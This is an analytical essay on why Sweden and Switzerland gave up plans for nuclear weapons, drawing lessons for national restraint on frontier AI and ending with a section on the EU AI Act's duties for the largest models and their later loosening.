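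In 1985, a series of articles by the journalist Christer Larsson in the magazine *Ny Teknik* started a public controversy over how far FOA had gone. Larsson alleged that a small group of ministers, officers and scientists had run a bomb programme in defiance of parliament, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first weapon. The government appointed Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer in the defence ministry, to investigate. In 1987, Forssberg rejected nearly all of Larsson's allegations. He found that FOA had stayed within the government's rules and had never used more than half a kilogram of plutonium in its research, about a twelfth of what one bomb required. But he also found that keeping the freedom to make nuclear weapons had been an important secondary motive for the research until 1968.

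Jonter takes a position between the two. He finds that FOA went beyond protection research at least a couple of times, to work out how a bomb could be made and what it would cost. He thinks the government probably introduced the term "protection research" to escape criticism. Larsson's figure of six months is hard to believe, because even in 1968 Sweden had no plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, no secure supply of heavy water and no finished system for delivering a bomb. But Forssberg and Jonter largely agree that Swedish scientists were also keeping open the option of building a bomb while the public believed they were studying how to survive a nuclear attack.

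The public debate therefore had much more effect on the decision to build than on the research. Thorsson and her allies could see how ministers voted but not what FOA was calculating. A country that banned the development of frontier AI but allowed research on how to defend against it would probably face the same difficulty, since much of the knowledge would be useful for both development and defence.

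### Neutrality as an argument for and against

Sweden's policy was to stay out of alliances in peacetime so that it could be neutral in war. Swedlund used this policy to argue for the bomb. A neutral country has no ally to rescue it, so it needs armed forces strong enough to deter an invader, and he thought that by the 1950s those forces had to include nuclear weapons. Erlander and other leading Social Democrats had accepted much the same argument.

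Undén drew the opposite conclusion. He feared that a Swedish bomb might provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear attack, and he thought a small neutral country could do more for its safety by promoting disarmament. According to Cole, the Soviet Union warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders came to think the bomb would make Sweden a more likely target in a war between East and West.

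Both sides wanted a neutral Sweden, so neutrality alone cannot explain why one of them won. Cole adds that nuclear weapons became incompatible with the country's image of itself as a model peaceful state. That is a better explanation, but the image developed largely while Sweden was still deciding. Sweden proposed a "non-nuclear club" of states at the United Nations in October 1961. In March 1962, at the invitation of the United States, it joined a new disarmament committee in Geneva. Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat who later won a Nobel Peace Prize, led Sweden's work there. The reasoning, as Jonter recounts it, was that Sweden would give up the bomb only if it had a part in disarmament and some hope of results. American officials were therefore encouraging the peaceful identity that later writers would use to explain Sweden's restraint.

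Sweden had not yet committed itself. In February 1962 it told the UN it would join a nuclear-free zone in Europe only if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. Jonter and Rosengren's *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* calls this a double-track policy: Sweden promoted international rules but wanted to be able to build a bomb if they failed.

The new identity also affected how Swedes remembered the old plans. The political scientist Stefan Lindström, whom Jonter cites, suggested that Swedish researchers neglected the bomb files for years because they were influenced by the country's image of neutrality. Once Sweden was known for disarmament, it seemed tactless to point out that leading Social Democrats had wanted the bomb. Anyone who judged by Sweden's reputation in the 1980s would have overestimated how peaceful its government had been thirty years earlier.

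### The other reasons to stop

Cole's economic argument is that Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once. The Social Democrats would not give up the welfare state, so the bomb had to compete with tanks, ships and aircraft for funding. The armed forces came to see it that way too. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried that the bomb would draw funding from its new fighter.

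Military strategy was also changing. The Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with a huge nuclear strike at the start of a war, and Swedish planners began to reconsider how useful nuclear weapons would be to them. By 1965 the Supreme Commander was calling the bomb a political matter and asking only for money to continue research. The Conservatives could have rallied around an officer who pushed for the bomb as hard as Swedlund had in 1954, but no one at the top of the armed forces was still doing so.

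American protection probably made the change easier. The US National Security Council wrote in 1960 that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Sources disagree about how much of this Sweden knew. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo*, from the Polish research institute OSW, states that Stockholm secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear ones. Jonter, who has worked on the subject for decades, finds no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government. He thinks Swedish commanders inferred it from their close contacts with American officers, and after 1960 most of their planning assumed American help. On either account the expectation was secret, so although it can explain why generals stopped asking for the bomb, it can't explain why ordinary Swedes stopped wanting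 one.

The United States also influenced what Sweden could build. By 1960 it firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, and it could withhold the American missile systems it let Sweden buy and manufacture. At the end of the 1950s it lowered the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons, and it is harder to get weapons-grade material from a light-water reactor than from a heavy-water one. Sweden decided that heavy-water reactors were too expensive to run when it could have cheaper light-water ones. It never built its planned heavy-water plant at Ljungaverk or operated its second heavy-water power reactor, at Marviken.

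This undid the bargain of 1949. FOA had argued in 1955 that most of the money spent on a bomb would also benefit civilian nuclear power, so Sweden could prepare to build one and waste little if it later decided not to. That argument was already weakening before the switch to light water, because AB Atomenergi reported in January 1958 that a reactor built only for weapons would work better than one that also made electricity. After the switch, a bomb programme would have needed its own reactors, fuel and heavy water, and these would not have produced electricity. American fuel prices may have done more to make the bomb expensive than campaigners' arguments about its cost.

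### What the delay accomplished

These causes explain why Sweden signed the treaty in 1968 better than the public debate does, but they are weaker at explaining why it had not already committed to a bomb. In February 1956 the prime minister, the Conservatives and the armed forces all favoured one, and the Liberals leaned the same way. A year later, more of the public supported a bomb than opposed it. The United States had not yet cut its fuel prices or settled on firm opposition, and Swedish commanders had not yet begun to rely on American help. The main obstacle was the split among the Social Democrats, which Thorsson was prepared to make public.

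Perhaps the delay would have happened anyway. In 1955 FOA expected to need eight to ten years to make a weapon even with immediate approval, and in 1958 AB Atomenergi estimated that it could start producing plutonium in 1965. If parliament had approved the bomb in 1958, the United States would still have had about seven years to offer cheap fuel and threaten to withhold missiles. Jonter himself traces the outcome to the slow and complicated technology, which gave opponents time to organise.

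Giving up a bomb is harder for a country that has started building one than for a country that has yet to decide. After a yes vote, Sweden would have ordered reactors, hired hundreds of specialists and written the weapons into its war plans. To reverse course, ministers would have had to cancel a national programme under American pressure and explain why they had been wrong. Because Sweden had not committed itself, Erlander could change his mind without saying so in public, the Conservatives and the generals could let the matter drop, and the treaty ended a project that parliament had never approved. It is reasonable to credit the public debate with keeping Sweden uncommitted until the bomb was easy to refuse, and with making it difficult to approve by the mid-1960s.

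Erlander's skill mattered too. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without him, and a leader determined to have the bomb might have faced down Thorsson or formed a majority with the Conservatives and Liberals. But Erlander had wanted the bomb himself, and waiting was so useful to him because of the opposition in his party.

The delay could have ended in a Swedish bomb. FOA's knowledge grew throughout, and supporters had agreed to wait partly because they expected to be better prepared at the end. If the Soviet Union had attacked a neighbour in 1962, or the disarmament talks had collapsed, Sweden might have used its freedom of action to build one. The delay led to restraint because most of what changed in those years counted against the bomb, and because, unlike with frontier AI, no company could build one while the government deliberated.

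### How firm the identity proved

In the 1990s, Cole described Sweden's renunciation of the bomb as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban. The policy behind it was non-alignment, which both sides of the debate had appealed to in the 1950s and which Sweden ended by joining NATO in 2024. Sweden now relies on American nuclear weapons for protection and sits on the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. The Social Democratic government that led Sweden towards membership said it had not agreed to have nuclear weapons on Swedish soil, and the main parties of the right supported that reservation.

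In October 2025 Swedish Gripen fighters took part for the first time in exercises to escort and protect NATO's nuclear missions. A year later they joined Steadfast Noon, the alliance's annual nuclear exercise, as Regeringskansliet announced in *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026).

The debate about a Swedish bomb reopened on 10 January 2026, when the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article arguing that Swedes had to discuss having their own nuclear weapons, however little they wanted to. The article cast doubt on whether Sweden could count on the United States, or on future governments in France and Britain. CSIS's *Nordic Nukes* attributes the wider Nordic debate partly to the Greenland crisis of 2026, which it calls a strategic shock to the region. Later in January, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson confirmed that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about nuclear cooperation,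 but called the talks "not very precise yet" (Breaking Defense's *Sweden eyes Franco British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026)).

In late February Defence Minister Pål Jonson said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime. Kristersson, visiting a French aircraft carrier in Malmö, ruled out hosting them in peacetime but said that a war could change the situation (AFP, *Sweden's PM rules out hosting French nuclear arms in peacetime*, 2026). By early May French and Swedish officials had held their first meeting on European nuclear deterrence, the Swedish broadcaster SVT reported (Fakti, *France may deploy nuclear weapons in Sweden*, 2026). On 19 November Ruitenberg reported that the two countries had held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise, without actual nuclear weapons (*France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026).

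Public opinion on a Swedish bomb has changed much less. OSW reports that in a January 2026 survey by the polling firm Novus, 68% of Swedes opposed developing one and 17% supported it. The figures were almost the same in 1965, before the end of the Cold War, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the end of Swedish non-alignment. Swedes were more divided about American nuclear weapons on Swedish soil, with 55% against and 41% in favour.

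This suggests that the identity was firm but applied only to building nuclear weapons. Most Swedes still think theirs is not a country that builds them, and no major political force is trying to change that, but many accept protection from another country's weapons. Swedes in the 1960s had a similar arrangement without knowing it, because their generals were already counting on American help. Refusing to build a bomb is also easier now, because Sweden has no uranium enrichment plant and would have to rebuild much of what it had in 1968. The identity would face a harder test if Sweden lost confidence in the United States and could not get a credible promise of protection from France or Britain.

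Opponents of nuclear weapons are still active. On 11 November 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a doctors' group and the Alva Myrdal Centre held an event in parliament on what happens when deterrence fails. Jonter spoke, as did Tytti Erästö, who argued that nuclear deterrence is unsustainable as a security strategy (SIPRI (2026)). But today's opponents have no one in a position equivalent to Thorsson's in 1956. In September's election the parties of the left and the Centre Party together won slightly more seats than the right, but they could not agree on a government. The Centre Party then joined Kristersson's new coalition, in which Jonson remains defence minister (Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026)). OSW had expected the talks with Paris and London to continue even if the Social Democrats won.

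## Why did Switzerland forgo the bomb after its voters refused to ban it?

On 1 April 1962 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons, with 34.8% in favour. On 26 May 1963 they also rejected a milder proposal to give them the final say on whether the army acquired such weapons, with 37.8% in favour. Switzerland still has no nuclear weapons, and neither does Sweden, where opponents of the bomb never had to win a ballot.

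The Swiss government mostly wanted to be able to get nuclear weapons if they spread to other countries, and it was reluctant to pay for much more than studies. After a scandal over fighter jets in 1964, the army no longer had the trust it would have needed to go further. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then legally barred Switzerland from acquiring the bomb, although a small committee kept the option open on paper until 1988. The two votes did little to make Switzerland forgo the bomb, and the first may even have encouraged the planners.

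### The two initiatives

Swiss citizens can propose a change to the constitution, called a popular initiative, by collecting enough signatures. It passes only if it wins a majority of the vote both nationwide and in most cantons, the states that make up the country. Until 1971 only men could vote in federal ballots, so Swiss women who opposed the bomb, as Inga Thorsson did in Sweden, could campaign but had no vote.

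The first initiative came from the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament, founded in May 1958. It would have prohibited making, importing, transporting, storing or using nuclear weapons on Swiss territory. Several prominent Social Democrats helped to found the Movement, but their party's right wing publicly opposed the plan. As Bolliger (2010) recounts in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, the party tried to reconcile the two sides at a special congress in October. It opposed a ban and launched its own initiative to require a popular vote on any decision to give the army nuclear weapons. The party thus proposed leaving the decision to voters, whereas Tage Erlander had handled a similar split in Sweden by postponing it.

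The ban came to a vote first, and lost by 537,138 votes to 286,895 and by 18 cantons to 4. Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, lists only two national organisations that backed it, the Swiss Peace Council and the communist Party of Labour. Supporters said that defending Switzerland with nuclear weapons would be collective suicide, and that a bomb would make a small country a target without frightening anyone. Opponents thought a ban premature because they expected small, "clean" bombs to be possible soon. The officers' association campaigned hard against the ban, while Protestant clergy and scientists were divided.

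The only cantons to vote yes were French-speaking Neuchâtel (70.7%), Vaud (63.7%) and Geneva (60.5%), and Italian-speaking Ticino (52.8%). Every German-speaking canton voted no, and in parts of central Switzerland the yes share was well under 20%. Language does not fully explain the result, since Fribourg and Valais have French-speaking majorities and also voted no.

Party advice may have widened the divide between the language regions. In 1962 the national Social Democrats recommended voting no, but their branches in Ticino and the mostly French-speaking cantons recommended voting yes. But when the party recommended a yes vote everywhere in 1963, only Basel-Stadt changed sides. In a lower-house debate in December 1962, the committee chairman Alfred Borel described German-speaking Switzerland as more firmly attached to the country's military traditions. He thought the French and Italian speakers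 were perhaps more troubled by what nuclear weapons could do (Swiss National Council, *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen*, 1962).

The second campaign was largely about who should decide. Social Democrats said that letting citizens vote on minor questions but not on this one betrayed democracy, and complained that politicians often followed the army's leaders uncritically. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, replied that a popular vote would be too slow in an emergency, and that ministers could not tell voters enough to decide well without revealing military secrets. In the December debate another committee spokesman, Hayoz, recalled that a defence bill had only narrowly survived a popular vote in 1935, shortly before the Second World War.

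Parliament nearly avoided the second vote. The Social Democrats were ready to withdraw their initiative in return for an optional referendum, which takes place only if enough citizens or cantons demand one. Borel's committee split 11 to 11 on whether to have the government look into this, and the chairman broke the tie in favor. After reading the government's report, the committee rejected the idea by 12 votes to 11. The Social Democrats then campaigned listlessly in German-speaking Switzerland and did not print a poster. The second initiative won a larger share of the vote than the first, but about 13,000 fewer votes because turnout fell from 55.6% to 48.8%.

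Opponents of both initiatives also appealed to the fear of communism, which had been strong since Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. They accused the supporters of weakening the country's will to defend itself. In 1963 they claimed that enemies of the state who wanted to weaken resistance to world revolution were at work alongside naive pacifists. Hayoz accepted that the Social Democrats had acted in good faith, but said their initiative was dangerous simply because hostile forces would exploit it. An honest pacifist could hardly answer this argument, because it did not depend on his own beliefs. The Movement denied serving communist propaganda, but the Party of Labour had been its only national party ally in 1962. Sweden's main campaign against the bomb had barred communists from prominent positions to avoid the same charge.

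### Neutrality as a reason for the bomb

Swiss interest in the bomb began in secret. In February 1946 the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, instructed a new commission of scientists to work towards a Swiss bomb, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*. The same year he told parliament that Switzerland was not planning nuclear armament. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a government history that draws on internal files, calls that statement a "rather liberal interpretation" of the secret instructions.

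On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council publicly declared that, in keeping with Switzerland's centuries-old tradition of armed defence, the army must have the most effective weapons, including nuclear weapons, to preserve the country's independence and protect its neutrality. Many people took this as a decision to acquire nuclear weapons. In August the government explained that it had decided only to keep studying the question.

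The campaigners against the bomb appealed to neutrality too. They said that a neutral country and the birthplace of the Red Cross should not seek atomic bombs, and that acquiring them would violate neutrality and bring Switzerland closer to NATO. The government answered in 1961 that neutrality was no obstacle, and its supporters added that only a strong army could defend neutrality.

Neutrality also limited how Switzerland could get a bomb. In its 1961 report the Federal Council said the question would stay open until Switzerland could acquire nuclear weapons without affecting its sovereignty or neutrality. A bomb from a NATO country might not have met that condition. In March 1960 the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, wanted to ask the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for commercial offers, and to propose cooperation on tests to France and Sweden. The government refused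 and forbade such enquiries without its permission.

In October 1958 a senior Swiss official, Rudolf Bindschedler, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would arm itself only if the three existing nuclear powers lost their monopoly. France ended that monopoly with its first test in February 1960, yet a month later the Federal Council would not even let Annasohn ask for prices. The Council was therefore more reluctant than its public declaration suggested.

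Both sides wanted to defend Switzerland's tradition of neutrality, but they disagreed about what it required. Although national identity influenced which arguments Swiss politicians found respectable, nobody could have predicted from that tradition alone whether the country would build a bomb. A neutral country considering frontier AI could likewise conclude that it needs its own model to avoid depending on a great power, or that it should stay out of the race.

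### The Mirage affair and the treaty

Planning picked up after the ban failed. In November 1963 an unsigned 58-page report laid out how Switzerland could make nuclear weapons itself. The general staff's planners put the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years for enriched uranium bombs, or 2.1 billion over 27 years for plutonium bombs. In April 1964 they studied the option of testing bombs underground, at a site where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres. In May they set a first requirement of 50 aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons each.

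The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Yet in its 1962 report opposing the second initiative, *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren für das Entscheidungsrecht*, the Swiss Federal Council had assured parliament that only tactical weapons would suit the Swiss army. It described these as small-calibre weapons with little radioactive effect, which people would soon regard as an extension of ordinary firearms. Voters therefore turned down a say over a weapon quite unlike the one planners were asking for a year later.

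The bombs were meant for the Mirage III S, a French fighter. In 1961 the government had asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 of the planes. On 24 April 1964 it asked for roughly 570 million more. The same day Annasohn applied for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium, work on centrifuges to enrich it and study weapon design.

The extra request for the Mirages led to the modern Swiss state's first parliamentary commission of inquiry, which concluded that the government had misled parliament. Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft, and Annasohn and the head of the air force lost their posts. On 5 June 1964 the government answered the nuclear request by letting the defence ministry employ one specialist.

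Switzerland could probably have afforded the cheaper programme. Spread over 35 years, 720 million francs comes to about 21 million a year, and the country still bought 57 Mirages. But the cost of those fighters had risen by about two thirds in three years, and the same ministry had produced the estimate for the bomb, a technology it had never used. The Mirage scandal gave parliament and ministers good reason to distrust that estimate.

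Technical limits also made an early bomb unlikely. The Swiss National Museum blames a lack of uranium, backward technology and too few qualified scientists, as well as a lack of money. But Stussi-Lauterburg writes that in 1945 no other small state was scientifically better prepared for the nuclear age. Both can be right, because a country can have excellent physicists and very little nuclear industry. Switzerland had bought about ten tons of uranium, at most a tenth of what Swedish scientists thought in 1954 that they needed. But Sweden had also been short of important equipment, and it had still come much closer to a bomb. Technical limits help explain why Switzerland could not build a bomb quickly, but they are a weaker explanation for why the government paid for so little research.

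After 1964 the planners repeatedly asked for more resources but received very little. A proposed working group would have grown from 15 to 52 full-time members in five years, but Nello Celio, who became defence minister in 1967, allowed only two or three people. In 1968 the general staff estimated that a force of 400 warheads, to be delivered within 15 years, would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year. Celio became finance minister that July, and in 1969 his new ministry refused 1.5 million francs for centrifuges.

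Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 27 November 1969, under pressure from the superpowers according to the National Museum. The treaty also addressed the fear of a German bomb, one of the main Swiss reasons for wanting the option, since West Germany signed a day later. But Switzerland did not ratify until 9 March 1977, and in April 1969 the defence ministry had set up a committee to preserve the knowledge needed to build a bomb if the treaty collapsed. This hedge cost very little, about 68,000 francs from 1970 to 1972, and the committee met 27 times in almost 20 years. Its members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store uranium, but none pointed out that the state already had five and a half tons in storage. The minister in charge ordered the committee's closure on 1 November 1988, and it ceased to exist at the end of that year.

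### Did neutrality change its meaning?

The political scientist Ursula Jasper concludes that political and cultural changes in Swiss society altered what policy-makers took security and neutrality to mean, until the bomb no longer fitted either. She thinks this was the most important change and that accounts like this one leave it out. The usual explanation is that Switzerland wanted the bomb when it felt threatened and lost interest when it felt safer, but Jasper objects that the same threat can be understood in different ways. She studied the government's public statements on nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty publications by campaigners and other groups.

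Her account is weakest on 1964. The government stopped the planners from going further that June, within weeks of the Mirage request, and a new understanding of neutrality could hardly have spread that fast. The Federal Council also never withdrew its 1958 declaration. Even Celio, who disliked the nuclear plans, thought in 1967 that Switzerland should not sign the treaty without getting something in return, which sounds more like bargaining than a change of conviction.

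Swiss ministers' public statements also may not reflect what they believed. Kobelt had misled parliament in 1946, and the tactical weapons in the 1962 report differed greatly from the bombs in the army's plans. Jasper's sources can show that the government's public reasons changed, but without private papers they can't show that the new reasons changed the policy.

Jasper's explanation is more useful for the years after 1964, when nobody revived the programme. Memories of the Mirage affair faded, the country grew richer and East-West tension rose again around 1980. If only money and threats had mattered, one might expect the army to have asked for more. But in the early 1980s, members of the nuclear committee increasingly doubted that a Swiss bomb made sense. At the end of 1985 their chairman asked the defence minister to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be able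 to build one. The minister's reserved response disappointed him, and in 1986 he began to consider dissolving the committee. By then the treaty had made a bomb illegal for Switzerland, so it is unclear how much of this came from changed ideas rather than the law. But further studies were still legal, and ministers showed little interest in them.

### What the lost votes changed

The 1962 vote at first helped those who wanted a Swiss bomb. Stussi-Lauterburg calls the result a "stimulating signal", after which the intensive planning began. In its report that June, the Federal Council claimed that parliament, the people and the cantons had all agreed to keep the way to nuclear weapons open. The defeat of the ban's supporters let the government interpret the vote this generously, although a voter could reject a permanent ban without wanting a bomb.

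The Swiss campaigners seem to have been about as popular as the Swedish ones. In a 1957 poll, 36% of Swedes opposed a bomb, close to the share of Swiss voters who supported the ban five years later. But the Swedish opponents included members of the governing party's board who could threaten to split the party. The Swiss Social Democrats held two of the seven seats in government from the end of 1959, but they were as divided as Erlander's party and had recommended voting against the ban. A referendum counts every vote equally, so a determined minority loses even if it might have blocked the same decision inside a party.

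The campaigns forced the government to defend its policy in public. In reports in 1961 and 1962, it said that it had made no decision and that any nuclear weapon would have to be compatible with neutrality. Secrecy also became harder to maintain. In 1964 Paul Schmid, an expert working on the plans, complained that constantly having to lie went against his character, and Annasohn supported his request for openness. The government did not act on the request, but that December Helmut Hubacher, a Social Democrat, asked in parliament whether the defence ministry had a unit working on nuclear weapons, and who was in it.

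Fear of another vote may also have discouraged spending. In arguing against the 1963 initiative, the Federal Council had warned that scientists and companies would hardly begin expensive development work if voters might reject the result. Opponents could still have collected signatures for a new initiative at any time, and an actual purchase with a known price would have been an easier target than a hypothetical one. Stussi-Lauterburg lists Switzerland's tradition of democratic legitimation among the things that slowed the bomb, but he attributes the decisive refusal of 1964 to the Mirage affair. Parliament, to which voters had left the nuclear decision, held the programme back through an inquiry into aircraft.

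### The initiative on the UN ban treaty

Swiss campaigners are trying the same channel again. The UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021, forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use them. Switzerland helped start the process that led to the treaty. In 2010 its foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, called nuclear weapons unusable, immoral and illegal, and Swiss diplomats organised joint statements on the humanitarian effects of using them. But Switzerland drew back as it became clear that the nuclear powers and their allies would stay out (Schepers 2023, *Switzerland, Nuclear Disarmament and the Origins of the Ban Treaty*). It voted for the text in 2017 but did not sign it. Swissinfo reports that parliament called on the government in 2018 to join, and that the government declined in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

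On 23 December 2025 an alliance of campaigners submitted an initiative that would oblige Switzerland to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They had collected 135,000 signatures, according to Le News, of which 105,674 were officially counted as valid. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Evangelical People's Party support the initiative, as do groups such as Greenpeace. In *Medienmappe Einreichung Atomwaffenverbot* (2025), a press kit from the Group for a Switzerland without an Army (GSoA), the alliance presents joining as the logical continuation of Switzerland's humanitarian and neutral tradition.

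The Swiss Federal Council again draws a different conclusion from much the same tradition. On 1 April 2026, 64 years to the day after the first vote, it recommended that the people and cantons reject the initiative, and it offered no counter-proposal. In its *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026), the council says it shares the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but considers joining the treaty a purely symbolic act that could harm Switzerland's security and its cooperation with important partners. It also objects to writing the commitment into the constitution because that would reduce its flexibility. Some members of the right-wing People's Party, which usually opposes international treaties, have supported this one because it would hinder closer ties with NATO.

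Switzerland already renounced the bomb in 1977. If it joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, it would also give up the option of openly placing itself under another country's nuclear protection, which a 2018 government report listed as a disadvantage, and perhaps some military cooperation with its neighbours. Those are real sacrifices, but smaller than the one voters refused to make in 1962.

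The public seems to favour joining the nuclear weapons ban. Bluewin's *Swiss population clearly says yes to nuclear weapons ban* reports clear support in a survey by the polling firm Demoscope, though the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which backs the initiative, commissioned the survey. Support for Swiss initiatives also tends to fall once the opposing campaign begins, and this one needs a majority of cantons as well as voters. The government gave its foreign ministry until autumn 2026 to send parliament a dispatch on the initiative, and parliament makes its own recommendation before the vote.

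## Does the EU's view of itself as a regulator restrain its own frontier AI?

The European Union passed the world's first broad law on artificial intelligence in 2024, and its leaders like to present Europe as writing rules on everyone's behalf. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, called the coming AI Act a blueprint for the whole world. This self-image has led the EU to set conditions on the frontier models that companies sell in Europe, but it has not stopped Europeans from trying to build their own. Since early 2025 the Commission and several governments have offered money and computing power to help them.

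### Where the self-image comes from

In *Normative Power Europe: A Contradiction in Terms?* (2002), the political scientist Ian Manners argued that the EU's main source of influence was its ability to shape what other countries regard as normal. Scholars had long debated whether the EU was a purely economic power or might become a military one, and Manners thought both sides were missing this influence. He traced it to the EU's origins after the Second World War and to treaties that commit it to peace, liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights.

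His main example was the death penalty. European states gave it up at home, made abolition a condition of joining the EU, and then pressed other countries to follow, including the United States and China, where they had little to gain by raising the matter.

Adrian Hyde-Price replied in 2006 that member states use the EU to pursue shared economic interests, and let it promote ethical causes only when these don't conflict with more important interests. Thomas Diez had objected in 2005 that describing the EU as a normative power helps create that identity by casting outsiders as less civilised, and makes Europeans less critical of themselves. Manners also held that what the EU is matters more than what it does or says, which can lead to circular reasoning about identity. The example of the death penalty avoids that problem, because Europeans bound themselves to abolition first and suffered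 some political damage for it.

The law professor Anu Bradford explains Europe's influence without relying on its ideals. Her 2012 article and 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*, describe how companies worldwide come to follow EU rules even outside Europe, where no treaty obliges them to. The EU can shape conduct abroad by setting conditions for access to its own market, and this power depends on five things. The market must be too large for companies to abandon. The EU needs the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules, and the will to make them stricter than other countries'. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be cheaper for companies to make one version of a product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

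Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. A company has to sell in Europe to reach its 450 million consumers, but it can train its models on any continent. Training a second model for Europe would be wasteful, which favours a single worldwide standard. But a company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with its Llama models that handle images. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

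Bradford's mechanism also works when Europeans show no restraint themselves. Sweden had to give up plans for its own bomb, but the EU can become a leading regulator of frontier AI while giving up very little that it was going to build.

### What the AI Act asks of the largest models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

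| Duty or power | What it involves | Does it limit building? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will | No |
| Evaluation | The developer tests the model, including with attempts to make it misbehave | No, though bad results may delay a release |
| Risk reduction | The developer assesses and reduces large-scale risks from the model's development, sale or use | Perhaps, because it mentions development |
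| Incident reporting | The developer reports serious incidents and possible fixes without undue delay | No |
| Cybersecurity | The developer protects the model and its hardware | No, though it adds to the cost |
| Commission orders | The Commission can demand safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mainly a limit on sale |

The duty to reduce risk comes closest to a limit on building. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out what that duty could mean. Independent experts drafted the code to show developers one way of complying. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The risks they must consider include cyberattacks, help with making biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. They also promise to report a serious disruption of critical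 infrastructure within two days and a major security breach, such as the theft of a model, within five.

The code could in principle restrain development, because a company that found its partly trained model unacceptably dangerous would have to fix it or stop developing it. But each company decides what risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral AI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral's signature is the most relevant to European self-restraint, because Europe's leading developer accepted the same terms as its American rivals.

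On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which would hurt the company. But the Act gives the Commission no clear power to forbid a training run, however large.

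The Act also doesn't cover research and development done before a model reaches the market, or military and national security uses. *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse* (Hauglid, 2026), an opinion piece by a Norwegian lawyer, concludes that the Act does not concern the uses that supposedly threaten humanity, and compares relying on it to expecting the rules for New Year's fireworks to prevent nuclear accidents.

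That goes a little too far. A model that can help hack a power grid is dangerous both before and after its release, and the Act covers it once it is released. The preamble also suggests that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which gives the Commission some basis for examining models that companies use only in-house. But Hauglid is right about the main gap, which is that the Commission would have a weak legal case against a European company that used a powerful model only in-house, to design its successor.

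Some parts of the Act bind Europeans in the way that abolishing the death penalty did. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including social scoring and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. European employers and governments could otherwise have used these products. The bans count as voluntary limits, but they restrict what people do with AI and have little to do with how capable a model is.

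### Loosening the rules

European governments were never united behind the duties on general-purpose models. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a seven-month-old developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The following month, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The binding duties survived, mainly because the European Parliament insisted on them.

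Industry tried again in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

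The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. Parliament and the member states agreed on the final AI changes in May 2026. They delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mid-sized companies received some of the lighter treatment the Act had reserved for small ones, and providers of existing image and text generators got a few extra months to start marking their output as artificial. The deal also banned apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

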